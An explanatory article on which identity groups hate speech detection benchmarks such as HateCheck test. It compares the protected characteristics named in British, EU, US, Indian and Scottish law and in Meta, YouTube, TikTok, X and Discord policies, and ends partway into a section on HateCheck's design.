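# Which identity groups hate speech detectors are tested on, and which are left out

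## Hate speech, protected groups and automated detectors

Hate speech is abuse that attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, a race or a sex. Social media platforms, news sites with comment sections and AI companies use software to find it, because human moderators are expensive and cannot keep up with the volume. Researchers test this software on collections of example texts, some hateful and some harmless, and count its mistakes. Every collection leaves out attacks on some groups. A good score on sentences about women and Muslims may be very weak evidence of how well the software handles attacks on older people or Sikhs.

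### Why the target matters

International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The working definition on the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* page covers communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, "on the basis of who they are". It lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender as examples, then adds the open-ended phrase "other identity factor". It excludes communication about states, public officials and tenets of faith, so mocking a doctrine is not hate speech under this definition, but attacking the people who believe in it can be.

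Most definitions share this dependence on the target. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, compared the wording of ten, five from international and civil-society bodies and five from platforms such as YouTube and TikTok. They concluded that all ten combine hostile content with a protected target, and that a text without such a target may be abusive or offensive but is not hate speech. (Some of the wording is looser than that. The Council of Europe phrase they quote is "for a variety of reasons".)

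*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) classifies "They should lock you up!" as threatening but not as hate speech, even when the person addressed belongs to a targeted group, because nothing in the words connects the threat to the group. The same threat becomes hate speech if it ends with a slur for that group. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, which documents the company's filtering service, makes the same distinction. It puts hateful content about chess players in the category "harassment" and reserves "hate" for eight listed traits, which do not include age.

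Some researchers define hate speech more broadly. Silva and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing the Targets of Hate in Online Social Media*, counted any offence motivated by bias against an aspect of a group, including physical and behavioural traits that hate crime law does not cover. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, wrote of hatred towards "a targeted group" without listing specific groups. Their main concern was the boundary between hate speech and language that is merely offensive, and they sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither.

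A protected characteristic is a trait, such as religion, that a law or rule forbids using as grounds for discrimination or attack. A protected group is the people who share one value of that trait, such as Muslims. Britain's Equality Act 2010, a discrimination law whose list of characteristics hate speech researchers often borrow, names "religion or belief" as a characteristic and treats people of the same religion or belief as the persons who share it. One characteristic can therefore include many groups. Religion includes Muslims, Jews, Hindus and Sikhs, and also people with no religion, because the Act counts a lack of religion too.

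A target group is whichever group a hateful text attacks, protected or not. Chess players can be one.

A post that attacks men for being men targets a protected group under the Equality Act, which protects both sexes. Yet the post does not count as hate in Dynamic, a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool detectors. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) explains that Dynamic's definition of hate excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. Dynamic's creators wanted to capture abuse of vulnerable or marginalised groups, which is a reasonable aim but differs from that of a law that protects both sexes.

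### Three kinds of detector

The trained classifier is the oldest of the three kinds of detector in use today. People read thousands of posts and mark each one as hateful or not, and a program adjusts itself until its outputs match their labels. Davidson and colleagues published a dataset of 24,783 tweets, of which 5.8% (roughly 1,400) are hateful. A classifier trained on it learns what hate looks like from those tweets, which cover only the groups their writers happened to attack.

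Such classifiers often do badly on datasets they were not trained on. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language-processing network, on several datasets in turn and scored it from 0 to 1, weighting hateful and harmless texts equally. It scored 0.80 to 0.82 on new texts from the dataset it was trained on. After training on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, it scored 0.273 on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. The datasets differ in their definitions, their sources and the people who labelled them, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

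Commercial moderation services are the second kind. A company runs the detector on its own computers, and clients send in text and get scores back but cannot inspect the model or its training data. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five of these services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a sister company of Google. Jigsaw's service, Perspective, processed 500 million requests a day in 2021, and academic researchers have often used it to measure online abuse. It will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

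The newest approach is to give a general language model written instructions. In October 2025, OpenAI released two downloadable models for this purpose, which classify text using a policy the developer supplies at the time of use (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The instructions can be very short. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, prints a prompt that defines hate speech as abuse targeted at a protected group or its members. The prompt lists the protected characteristics (race, religion, ethnicity, gender and sexual identity, disability and age) and tells the model to answer only "Hateful" or "Non-Hateful". The Tagalog version adds HIV status to the list.

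Changing which groups a trained classifier covers means collecting more human labels, because the list of groups is spread across the thousands of labels it was trained on. With a language model, the list is a line of text in the instructions that anyone can edit. These models also do well on the standard tests. In the comparison by Paschalides and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored about 0.98 on HateCheck, the highest of any system tested.

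### From a sentence to a decision

Suppose someone posts "I hate immigrants." The platform's software passes the sentence to a detector, which returns a score between 0 and 1, say 0.72. A higher score means more confidence that the text is hateful. The platform then flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. It would flag this post at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. A language model that answers with a single word doesn't show a score or threshold, but its answer still depends on a cutoff between hateful and acceptable text.

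The platform can then delete the post, hold it for a while, attach a warning, or stop recommending it to other users. Hartmann and colleagues describe some platforms that act on the score automatically and others that send texts scoring near the threshold to a human moderator. Jigsaw discourages full automation because its models make mistakes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns that clients who set their own cutoffs may have to recalibrate them.

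A detector that usually scores hateful texts above harmless ones can still miss most of the hate if its threshold is too high. Hartmann and colleagues ran Perspective on ToxiGen, a dataset of largely machine-written texts in which the hate is mostly implied. Given one hateful and one harmless text at random, Perspective scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. But at the threshold they used, it missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful texts but also flagged more harmless ones.

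Most comparisons between groups use two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of hateful texts that a detector misses, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags as hateful. For example, a test might have ten hateful and ten harmless sentences about Muslims. If a detector flags seven of the hateful sentences and two of the harmless ones, it has missed three hateful sentences, so its false negative rate is 30% and its false positive rate is 20%.

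Either error rate can be badly misleading on its own. In the same audit, Google's service received 200 toxic and 200 non-toxic texts about Jewish people and flagged 385 of the 400. (Toxicity is a broader label than hate speech and includes general rudeness.) The service missed at most 15 of the toxic texts, a false negative rate of no more than 7.5%, which looks excellent. But only 200 of the texts were toxic, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 non-toxic texts, a false positive rate of at least 92.5%.

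A false negative leaves an attack up for its targets to read, and Hartmann and colleagues note that people who lack protection may lose trust in a platform and leave it. A false positive silences someone who did nothing wrong, often a member of the group in question who was describing their own life, reusing a slur in a friendly way, or quoting an insult to object to it. A group can suffer both errors at once if a detector flags mentions of the group's name but misses subtler hostility.

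### Benchmarks and templates

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled texts on which researchers score and compare detectors. Because most definitions of hate speech depend on the target, the labels reflect a choice about which groups are protected. For example, *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) labels the test sentence "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful because capitalists are not a protected group, so a detector that flags it is marked wrong.

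Some benchmarks consist of real social media posts. These show how people write, but they make groups hard to compare, because the posts about one group may be harder to classify than the posts about another. Templates avoid this problem. A template is a test sentence with a blank for the group's name, such as "I hate [group]", so only the name changes from one group to the next. If a detector catches the sentence about Muslims but misses the one about women, the name caused the difference.

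HateCheck fills the blanks in its templates with the names of seven groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) counts 421 templates with identical wording for all seven, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless, for a total of 2,947 sentences. One of the classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested, trained on the Davidson tweets, labelled 34.9% of these sentences correctly when they were about women and between 69% and 74% when they were about any of the other six groups. That model is long out of date, but an average over all seven groups can hide a gap like this in newer models too.

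Templates also have drawbacks. Their sentences are short and blunt, and a sentence that works for every group leaves out the stereotypes specific to one group.

### How a group gets left out

Coverage is the set of groups for which a benchmark has enough labelled examples to measure a detector. A benchmark can leave out a group because it omits the whole characteristic. HateCheck's definition of hate speech includes age, but none of its seven groups is an age group, so a detector could miss every attack on older people and still get a perfect score. Datasets of real posts also leave groups out. Hartmann and colleagues report results for disabled people on two of the datasets in their group-by-group comparison, but not on a third, HateXplain. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *HateBench* that some training datasets contain no hate speech about refugees, so there was nothing to measure.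 In such cases the group gets no score, and a reader who sees only the average will not notice.

Other characteristics are tested, but with only one group each. HateCheck tests religion with Muslims and race with Black people. There is some evidence that detectors don't treat all religions alike or all races alike. On HateXplain, Hartmann and colleagues measured how well each service's scores separated hateful from harmless texts, with 50% equivalent to guessing. Google's service reached 82% for texts about Asian people and 68% for texts about Black people. Those were real posts, not templates, so part of the gap may come from harder examples. Even so, I would not infer the result for one racial group from the result for another.

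Combinations of traits can also go untested. Black women belong to two of HateCheck's seven groups, but its templates name one group at a time. Röttger and colleagues interviewed campaigners while designing the benchmark, and one told them, "As a black woman, I receive abuse that is racialised and gendered." The researchers suggested adding such combinations in future work. British law has a similar gap. The Equality Act 2010 contains a provision on discrimination based on two characteristics combined, but it was still not in force as of April 2026.

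Testing detectors on combinations of groups is difficult in practice because the number of combinations grows quickly. Seven groups make 21 possible pairs, which means three times as many sets of sentences to write and check. But flagging "I hate women" and "I hate Black people" separately is weak evidence that a detector will catch abuse of Black women, which may rely on stereotypes that appear in neither test.

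## Which groups the law and platform rules protect

Benchmark designers often take their protected groups from a law or from a platform's rules, and these lists differ a great deal. In Britain, an employer who turns down a 60-year-old for being too old usually breaks discrimination law. But someone in England who posts that old people are vermin does not commit a hate speech offence, because the English offences, unlike the Scottish ones, do not cover age.

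### Discrimination law and criminal law

Discrimination law governs how employers, shops, schools, landlords and public bodies treat people, and its lists of protected characteristics tend to be long. Section 4 of the *Equality Act 2010* names nine, including "marriage and civil partnership" and "pregnancy and maternity". Those two matter at work, where an employer might sack a woman for becoming pregnant, but they are less obvious subjects for hate speech. The Act can apply to abusive words, for example when a manager harasses an employee about her religion, but it does not regulate what one stranger posts about another.

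Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has an even longer list, which includes language, genetic features, political opinion and property. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law.

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 has shorter lists, which vary by setting. Title VII, on employment, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Title II, on hotels, restaurants and theatres, leaves out sex. Congress added protections for age and disability in later acts. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination under Title VII. American lawyers call the groups these laws cover "protected classes".

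Many criminal hate speech laws protect only a few groups. The EU's Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA on racism and xenophobia requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. States can protect more groups, but the Framework Decision doesn't require them to criminalise incitement to hatred of women, gay people or disabled people.

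In 1965, Parliament made inciting racial hatred an offence in England and Wales. It added religion in 2006 and sexual orientation in 2008, but the law still protects race more broadly. For race, the Public Order Act 1986 covers threatening, abusive or insulting words that are intended or likely to stir up hatred. For religion and sexual orientation, the words must be threatening and the speaker must intend to stir up hatred.

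Some criminal laws protect a long list of groups. The list in Scotland's Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act 2021, in force since April 2024, includes age, disability, transgender identity and variations in sex characteristics. Canada's Criminal Code has a similarly long list, which includes age, sex, disability, and gender identity or expression. Threats against people from unlisted groups are still illegal, because ordinary laws against threats and harassment apply whoever the victim is.

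Indian law on caste shows another difference, between protecting particular groups and protecting a characteristic. The Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act 1989 makes it a crime for someone outside these groups to abuse a member of a scheduled caste by caste name in public view. Scheduled castes are officially listed communities that historically suffered untouchability. Only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can belong to one, so the Act does not protect Christian or Muslim Dalits (people from castes once treated as untouchable). By contrast, Section 196 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that took effect in July 2024, punishes promoting enmity between groups on grounds such as religion, language and caste, whichever caste is the target.

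### Why the United States has no general hate speech offence

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from punishing most speech, including most hateful speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. It held that a state can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A statement such as "I hate immigrants" clearly does not meet that standard.

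In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the US Supreme Court struck down a city ban because it covered only certain subjects. St. Paul, Minnesota had banned symbols that arouse anger or alarm "on the basis of race, color, creed, religion or gender", and prosecuted a teenager for burning a cross on a Black family's lawn. The Court accepted that the city could prohibit "fighting words", meaning insults likely to provoke a fight, but not only those on subjects it chose. The majority pointed out that abuse based on political affiliation, union membership or homosexuality remained legal. In Europe, a list like St. Paul's would define a hate speech offence.

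Discrimination law survives free speech challenges because it mainly regulates conduct, such as refusing to hire someone. Hate crime laws survive for a similar reason, since they increase the punishment for an act that is already a crime, such as assault, when the offender chose the victim because of race or another listed trait.

The same amendment limits what a state can require of platforms. California's Assembly Bill 587 required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. In its *California Terms of Service Report* for late 2023, X said that its terms of service did not define "hate speech" or "racism", and pointed to its policy on "Hateful Conduct". X also sued over the law. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) omits the disclosures on content categories, citing the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *X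 Corp. v. Bonta* and the injunction that followed. American platforms therefore choose their own lists of protected groups, and publish them largely voluntarily.

### Open and closed lists

The Equality Act has a closed list of nine characteristics. A court can read "race" broadly, but it cannot add a tenth. The Charter bans discrimination on "any ground such as" the ones it names, so its list is open. The working definition from the UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech (2019) is also open, because it ends in "other identity factor".

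Section 130 of the German Criminal Code covers national, racial, religious and ethnic groups, as well as "sections of the population", a phrase that names no trait. In 2020 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne ruled that women are such a section. Before that ruling, someone working from the named traits could easily have concluded that section 130 did not cover misogyny.

| Text | What it governs | Characteristics it names | Open or closed |
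|---|---|---|---|
| *Equality Act 2010*, Britain | Discrimination | Sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, marriage or civil partnership | Closed |
| Civil Rights Act 1964, Title VII, US | Discrimination at work | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Closed |
| EU Charter, Article 21 | Discrimination under EU law | Sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, religion or belief, political or other opinion, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability, age, sexual orientation | Open |
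| EU Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA | Crime | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin | Closed, but states can add to it |
| German Criminal Code, section 130 | Crime | Nationality, race, religion, ethnic origin | Partly open ("sections of the population") |
| Public Order Act 1986, England and Wales | Crime | Race (including colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins), religion, sexual orientation | Closed |
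| Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act 2021 | Crime | Race (defined as in England), age, disability, religion, sexual orientation, transgender identity, variations in sex characteristics | Closed, but ministers can add sex |
| Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, section 196, India | Crime | Religion, race, place of birth, residence, language, caste, community | Open ("any other ground whatsoever") |
| UN Strategy on Hate Speech | Nothing (a policy, not a law) | Religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender | Open |

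The usual argument for a closed list is that people should be able to tell in advance what will get them punished. This matters more in criminal law than in a policy document. The argument for an open list is that new groups become targets, and a legislature may take years to add them.

A closed list is easier for benchmark designers to work with because they can check whether the test has sentences about every characteristic on the list. No test can cover everything under an open list, so designers have to pick groups, and two designers who start from the UN definition can reasonably pick different ones.

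### Recent changes in the law

Several legislatures have recently extended their criminal laws to protect more groups. In February 2025 the Australian parliament widened the federal offences of urging or threatening violence against groups, adding sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, intersex status and disability to a list that already included race and religion. The state of Victoria, whose vilification law had covered only race and religion, passed a law in April 2025 that added disability, sex, gender identity, sex characteristics and sexual orientation, but neither parliament added age.

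In the EU, the main addition is gender. Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states to pass laws by June 2027 that criminalise online incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by gender. In 2021 the European Commission proposed making hate speech an "EU crime", which would let the EU set minimum rules for more groups than the 2008 Framework Decision covers. The proposal needs the unanimous agreement of national governments and has stalled.

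Scotland left sex out of its 2021 Act, partly because the government was considering a separate law against misogyny. In May 2025 the government dropped the misogyny bill and said it would instead use its power to add sex to the 2021 Act. Canada's debate has been less about which groups to protect. Bill C-9, which the federal government introduced in September 2025, proposed new offences, including one for promoting hatred by displaying certain symbols.

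Courts can also change whom a list covers without changing its wording. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex. A transgender woman with a gender recognition certificate is therefore not a woman for the purposes of the Act, though it still protects her under "gender reassignment".

### The lists of Meta, YouTube, TikTok and X

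Platforms can remove legal speech, and their rules apply in many countries at once, so their lists of protected groups matter more than most statutes to people who build detectors. Much of the enforcement is automatic. TikTok (2025) reported that software identified and took down more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its guidelines.

The four large platforms publish the following lists. TikTok's is from the guidelines that took effect on September 13, 2025. TikTok announced that a new version would replace them on September 24, 2026, according to *Community Guidelines* (2026) by Too Long Didn't Read, which tracks changes to online terms.

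| Platform | Characteristics it protects | Partial or conditional protection |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's *Hateful Conduct* | Race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity, serious disease | Age, only alongside another characteristic; migrants and refugees, only from the most severe attacks |
| YouTube's *Hate speech policy* | Race, ethnicity, caste, nationality, immigration status, religion, disability, age, sex, gender, sexual orientation, military veterans, people harmed in a major violent event and their relatives | None in the list |
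| TikTok (2025) | Caste, disability, ethnicity, gender, race, religion, serious disease, sex, gender identity, immigration status, national origin, sexual orientation, tribe | "Age-related protections"; other attributes where TikTok has extra context |
| X | Race, ethnicity, national origin, caste, sexual orientation, gender, gender identity, religious affiliation, age, disability, serious disease | None in the list |

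All four platforms include caste, which the Equality Act does not name, and three include serious disease. Only YouTube protects veterans and the victims of major violent events, so a video claiming that the victims of a massacre were actors can break its hate speech rules whatever the victims' race or religion. Only X does not protect immigrants as a group, although an attack on them may also refer to their nationality or ethnicity.

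Meta divides attacks into two tiers and protects people on the basis of immigration status only in Tier 1. Tier 1 includes comparing people to insects or animals, calling them murderers or sexual predators, and hoping that they die or catch a disease. Tier 2 includes calls for exclusion, insults about intelligence or character, and some kinds of swearing. "Immigrants are cockroaches" therefore breaks the policy, but "No immigrants allowed!" does not. "No Mexicans allowed!" would break it, because national origin is protected in both tiers. Meta says this leaves room for people to criticise immigration policy.

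Meta's rule covers age only when an attack mentions it together with a protected characteristic, such as sex. "Old women are cockroaches" therefore breaks the rule, while "Old people are cockroaches" does not. Meta gives occupations some protection on the same condition.

TikTok lists protected attributes and also defines them as traits that people are born with, that they cannot change, or that would cause them severe psychological harm if others forced them to change the trait or attacked them for it. It allows additions, for example when a local non-governmental organisation supplies information about a region. In theory, a group that is not on the list could qualify in one country and not in another, which a single global benchmark would have trouble representing.

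Some companies have longer or more open-ended lists for other parts of their business. TikTok's advertising policy, *Discrimination, Harassment, and Bullying*, adds political or union affiliation, socio-economic background and veteran status, and lists age outright. It attributes the list to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and international conventions, though the Declaration does not mention veterans, caste or sexual orientation. X's policy on paid promotion, *Hateful content*, introduces its list with "but not limited to", a phrase missing from the X Rules for ordinary posts. Google, which owns YouTube, has a separate definition of *Hate speech* that ends with any other characteristic "associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization", a catch-all that YouTube's own list lacks. YouTube says it based its protected groups on existing laws and advice from experts in fields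 such as civil rights.

### What the platforms changed in 2025

In January 2025, Meta rewrote its "hate speech" policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". Meta kept the same ten protected characteristics but changed which kinds of attack it forbids. A comparison of the two versions on Meta's policy page shows the extent of these changes.

The old policy banned several kinds of statement that no longer appear in the rules:

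- expressions of hate, such as "I hate" or "I despise"
- claims that a group does not exist or should not exist
- comparisons of women to household objects or property, and references to transgender or non-binary people as "it"
- claims that one group is better than another, such as that men are superior to women.

The new version also contains exceptions for particular groups. Meta still bans calling people mentally ill because of their race or religion, but it now allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", citing political and religious debate. It also allows people to argue that women should not work in the military, the police or teaching, and to make the same argument about gay people if they base it on religious belief.

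Because of these exceptions, the list of protected characteristics alone no longer predicts which posts Meta will remove. Gay and transgender people are still on the list, but the policy permits an insult against them that it forbids against Muslims. If a researcher filled the template "[group] are mentally ill" with several groups and labeled every sentence hateful, a detector that followed Meta's rules exactly would disagree with some of those labels.

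The simplest template, "I hate [group]", is also harder to label than before. Under the old rules, "I hate women" clearly broke Tier 2. The introduction to the new policy still mentions "expressions of contempt or disgust", but the detailed rule now covers only expressions that suggest the target makes people sick, so a moderator could reasonably decide either way. "I hate immigrants" did not break the rules even before the rewrite, because the old rules protected immigrants only from the worst attacks.

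Meta also removed a sentence from the introduction saying that it banned hate speech because such speech creates intimidation and exclusion and may promote offline violence. Its report on human rights in 2024 does not assess any of these January 2025 policy changes, which it excludes in a footnote (Meta, 2025).

Tubefilter's *YouTube’s removal of “gender identity” from hate speech rules* (2025) reported in April that YouTube had deleted "gender identity and expression" from its list of protected groups. The company had also removed an example of hate speech that described a protected group's status as a mental illness. An older version of the list, on Google's *Transparency Report* site, names gender identity separately from "sex/gender", while the current one has only "Sex, Gender, or Sexual Orientation". Whether transgender people lost any protection depends on how YouTube's moderators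 read "gender", which the published policy does not make clear.

LinkedIn made a similar change in July 2025, when it removed its hate speech protections for transgender people, according to Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' terms. But TikTok's guidelines of September 2025 still list gender identity as a protected attribute, and they ban deliberately calling transgender people by a former name or the wrong gender.

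Platforms keep changing their rules, but a benchmark's definition of hate speech stays the same. A test set from 2020 can still show whether a detector recognises hostility towards transgender people, but not whether it applies Meta's or YouTube's current rules.

### Older people, Dalits and homeless people under each list

The sentence "[group] are vermin" is dehumanising whichever group fills the blank, so the only question is whether the group is protected. The table below shows whether each list of protected characteristics covers three groups. "Yes" means that the list covers the characteristic, not that posting the sentence would be illegal. For the discrimination laws, it means that the characteristic would count if, for example, an employer fired someone because of it. The table also includes the gaming chat platform Discord because its *Hateful Conduct Policy Explainer* names housing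 status and socioeconomic status.

| List | Older people | Dalits | Homeless people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Equality Act 2010* | Yes | Probably, through ethnic origin | No |
| Civil Rights Act, Title VII | No (a separate act covers workers aged 40 and over) | Unsettled | No |
| EU Charter, Article 21 | Yes | Probably, through social origin or birth | Possibly, through property or the open wording |
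| EU Framework Decision | No | Possibly, through descent | No |
| German section 130 | Possibly, as a section of the population | Possibly | Possibly, as a section of the population |
| Public Order Act, England and Wales | No | Possibly, through ethnic origin | No |
| Scottish Act of 2021 | Yes | Possibly, through ethnic origin | No |
| Indian section 196 | Possibly, through the open wording | Yes | Possibly, through the open wording |
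| UN Strategy | Possibly, through the open wording | Probably, through descent | Possibly, through the open wording |
| Meta | Only with another characteristic | Yes | No |
| YouTube | Yes | Yes | No |
| TikTok (2025) | Through separate age protections | Yes | Not by name |
| X | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discord | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The lists mostly give clear answers about older people, but they disagree. Britain's discrimination law covers age in detail. Falkirk Council's *Protected characteristics by Equality Act 2010* explains that words such as "elderly" and "pensioner" can indicate an age group, and that the Act also protects people whom others mistakenly place in one. These protections don't cover a post about pensioners in general, which has to meet the narrower criminal test. The post could be part of a hate speech crime in Edinburgh but not in London. Even in Scotland, prosecutors would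 have to prove that the author intended to stir up hatred.

Dalits have the opposite problem, because every platform in the table protects caste by name but most of the laws outside India do not. Since 2013, section 9 of Britain's Equality Act has required ministers to make caste an aspect of race. In 2018 the government decided not to do so and said it would rely on the courts. That decision had some basis in *Chandhok v Tirkey* (2014), in which an employment appeal judge held that caste can sometimes fall within "ethnic origins". The UN committee that monitors the convention against racial discrimination has said since 2002 that the convention's term "descent" includes caste, a reading that India rejects.

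Meta's rules are unusually specific about Dalits, listing the stereotype of them as menial labourers alongside Holocaust denial and blackface. A detector could catch "Dalits are vermin" from the word "vermin" alone, but it would need some information about caste to catch the labourer stereotype.

Homeless people have the least protection. None of the four large platforms names housing or poverty in its rules for ordinary posts, though TikTok's rules for advertisers prohibit attacks on people for being poor. Part 1 of the *Equality Act 2010* contains a duty on certain public authorities to consider socio-economic inequalities when they make strategic decisions, but this does not make homelessness a protected characteristic.

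A benchmark built on Discord's list would therefore label "Homeless people are vermin" as hateful, but one built on YouTube's list would not.

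## How HateCheck reduces ten protected characteristics to seven tested groups

HateCheck takes its list of ten protected characteristics from discrimination law, not from any platform's rules. Its test sentences name only seven groups of people, and three of the characteristics have no sentences. Researchers were still scoring new language models on HateCheck in late 2026, so the choices its designers made in 2020 still affect which failures anyone finds.

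### Ten characteristics from three legal texts

Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. The ten protected characteristics they list are race, religion, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, gender identity, pregnancy, familial status, and national or ethnic origin. They write that this list broadly reflects "international legal consensus", and cite Britain's Equality Act 2010, the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

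Those three texts overlap less than the phrase suggests. The 1964 Act leaves out age and disability, and only the Equality Act makes pregnancy a separate characteristic. None of the three includes familial status, a category from the American Fair Housing Act that mostly means having children under 18 at home. The Charter also includes several traits that HateCheck's list leaves out. The ten are a reasonable selection, but another team could have chosen differently from the same texts.

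In his doctoral thesis, *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, Röttger (2023) explains why he prefers a definition of hate speech tied to protected groups. The main alternative, counting any text that expresses hate, requires readers to guess at the writer's feelings and might include even "I hate you". Röttger compares hate speech to hate crime, arguing that abuse can hurt someone badly without being hate speech, just as most crimes are not hate crimes. To show how legal lists of protected characteristics differ, he notes that an American employment law protects military veterans and that the United Arab Emirates does not protect sexual orientation.

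HateCheck takes its protected characteristics from the law, but it also counts legal speech as hateful, because Röttger considers illegality too strict a standard for defining hate speech. "I hate women" is therefore a hateful test case, even though the English hate speech offences do not cover sex.

### One group for each characteristic

The table below matches each characteristic to the group that represents it in the test sentences. The last column gives examples of people the sentences never mention.

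| Characteristic in the definition | Group in the test sentences | Examples of people left out |
|---|---|---|
| Age | None | Older people, teenagers |
| Pregnancy | None | Pregnant women, new mothers |
| Familial status | None | Single mothers, parents of young children |
| Sex | Women | Men |
| Gender identity | Trans people | Non-binary people, unless "trans" includes them |
| Sexual orientation | Gay people | Bisexual people |
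| Race | Black people | Asian people, Indigenous people |
| National or ethnic origin | Immigrants | Poles, Nigerians, Roma |
| Religion | Muslims | Jewish people, Sikhs, Hindus, atheists |
| Disability | Disabled people | People named by a condition, such as autistic people |

HateCheck leaves out Jewish people, who could have been included under either religion or ethnic origin. It therefore cannot reveal a fault like the one Hartmann and colleagues found in Google's service, which flagged nearly all the non-toxic texts about Jewish people.

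HateCheck narrows disability the least, because the group it tests, "disabled people", includes everyone the characteristic protects. A detector could still do worse on sentences about autistic or deaf people than on sentences that use the general term.

Röttger and colleagues use immigrants to represent national origin, but the two match poorly. Someone born in Chicago to Mexican parents has a Mexican national origin and is not an immigrant. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* points out that HateCheck's definition does not mention immigration status. A detector that applied the definition literally could therefore classify "I hate immigrants" as not hateful, and HateCheck would count that as an error.

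The same mismatch affected the choice of slurs. For most groups, the researchers took the two or three slurs that users of hatebase.org, a crowdsourced lexicon of hate speech, had logged most often. The site had no category for immigration status, so they picked two slurs themselves, a term for refugees used by the European far right and an American slur for Mexican immigrants.

Röttger and colleagues trace each kind of sentence in HateCheck to earlier research or to an interview. They give no comparable explanation for choosing the seven groups.

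### How the researchers built the tests

HateCheck's main purpose was to find which kinds of sentence detectors misclassify. It borrows the idea of functional testing from software engineering. Each of its 29 tests checks one ability, using sentences whose correct labels are known. One checks whether a detector can handle negation, as in "No Muslim deserves to die", which is harmless although most of its words could come from a threat.

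To decide what to test, the researchers reviewed earlier studies and interviewed 21 employees of 16 non-governmental organisations in Britain, Germany and the United States. Most of the organisations monitor and report online hate, and many are "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms prioritise. Others offer legal help or represent groups such as Muslims and LGBT+ people. Few interviewees had a technical background, but most had been targets of online hate. The interviewers asked open questions, such as what moderation systems get wrong. The most common complaint was that systems punish people who quote hate speech to condemn it, and two of the 29 tests cover this.

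The reading and interviews produced 59 candidate tests. Röttger and colleagues dropped any that involved images, languages other than English, or context outside a single text. They also dropped subjects on which people disagree about what is hateful, such as humour, which one interviewee called "a value judgment thing". Of the 29 remaining tests, 18 contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones.

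HateCheck's lead author wrote most of its original 3,901 sentences in three weeks in late 2020, and two colleagues reviewed them. The sentences averaged about nine words. Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five annotators checking each sentence. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label for all but 22 sentences. The researchers deleted those 22 and every other sentence made from the same templates, 173 sentences in total, which left 3,728.

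When annotators had doubts about a sentence for one group, HateCheck deleted its template for all seven, so each group kept the same number of sentences. Deleting only a sentence about women, for example, would have left women with fewer sentences than Muslims. The 421 remaining shared templates each cover all seven groups and account for 2,947 of the 3,728 sentences.

The other 781 sentences are less evenly divided among the seven groups. Some name no group, and many involve slurs. The test for reclaimed slurs, insults that a group's members use among themselves in a friendly way, has 81 sentences. By my count of the published figures, 47 use slurs reclaimed by gay people, 19 use a slur reclaimed by Black people, 15 use one reclaimed by women, and none use slurs reclaimed by the other four groups. A detector's score on this test therefore mostly reflects how it handles slurs reclaimed by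 gay people.

Adding an eighth group to HateCheck would have taken roughly one more week of work by a trained annotator. A computer could fill the 421 blanks for the new group almost instantly, but five people would then have to check each new sentence, for a total of 2,105 labels. Each of the ten annotators handled around 2,000 sentences in a week.

A template may not suit every group. One of HateCheck's templates is "I'd rather die than date [group]." With "Muslims" in the blank, it is clearly prejudiced. With "old people", it might be a 20-year-old's blunt remark about age gaps, and annotators could easily disagree about the label. Under HateCheck's rules, that disagreement would have removed the template for all the groups, so adding a group that fit the templates poorly could have shrunk the suite. The fit is imperfect even among the existing seven groups. "I'd rather die than date women"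 is labeled hateful, but a gay man could say it as a crude joke about his own preferences.

### Why "Artists are parasites" counts as harmless

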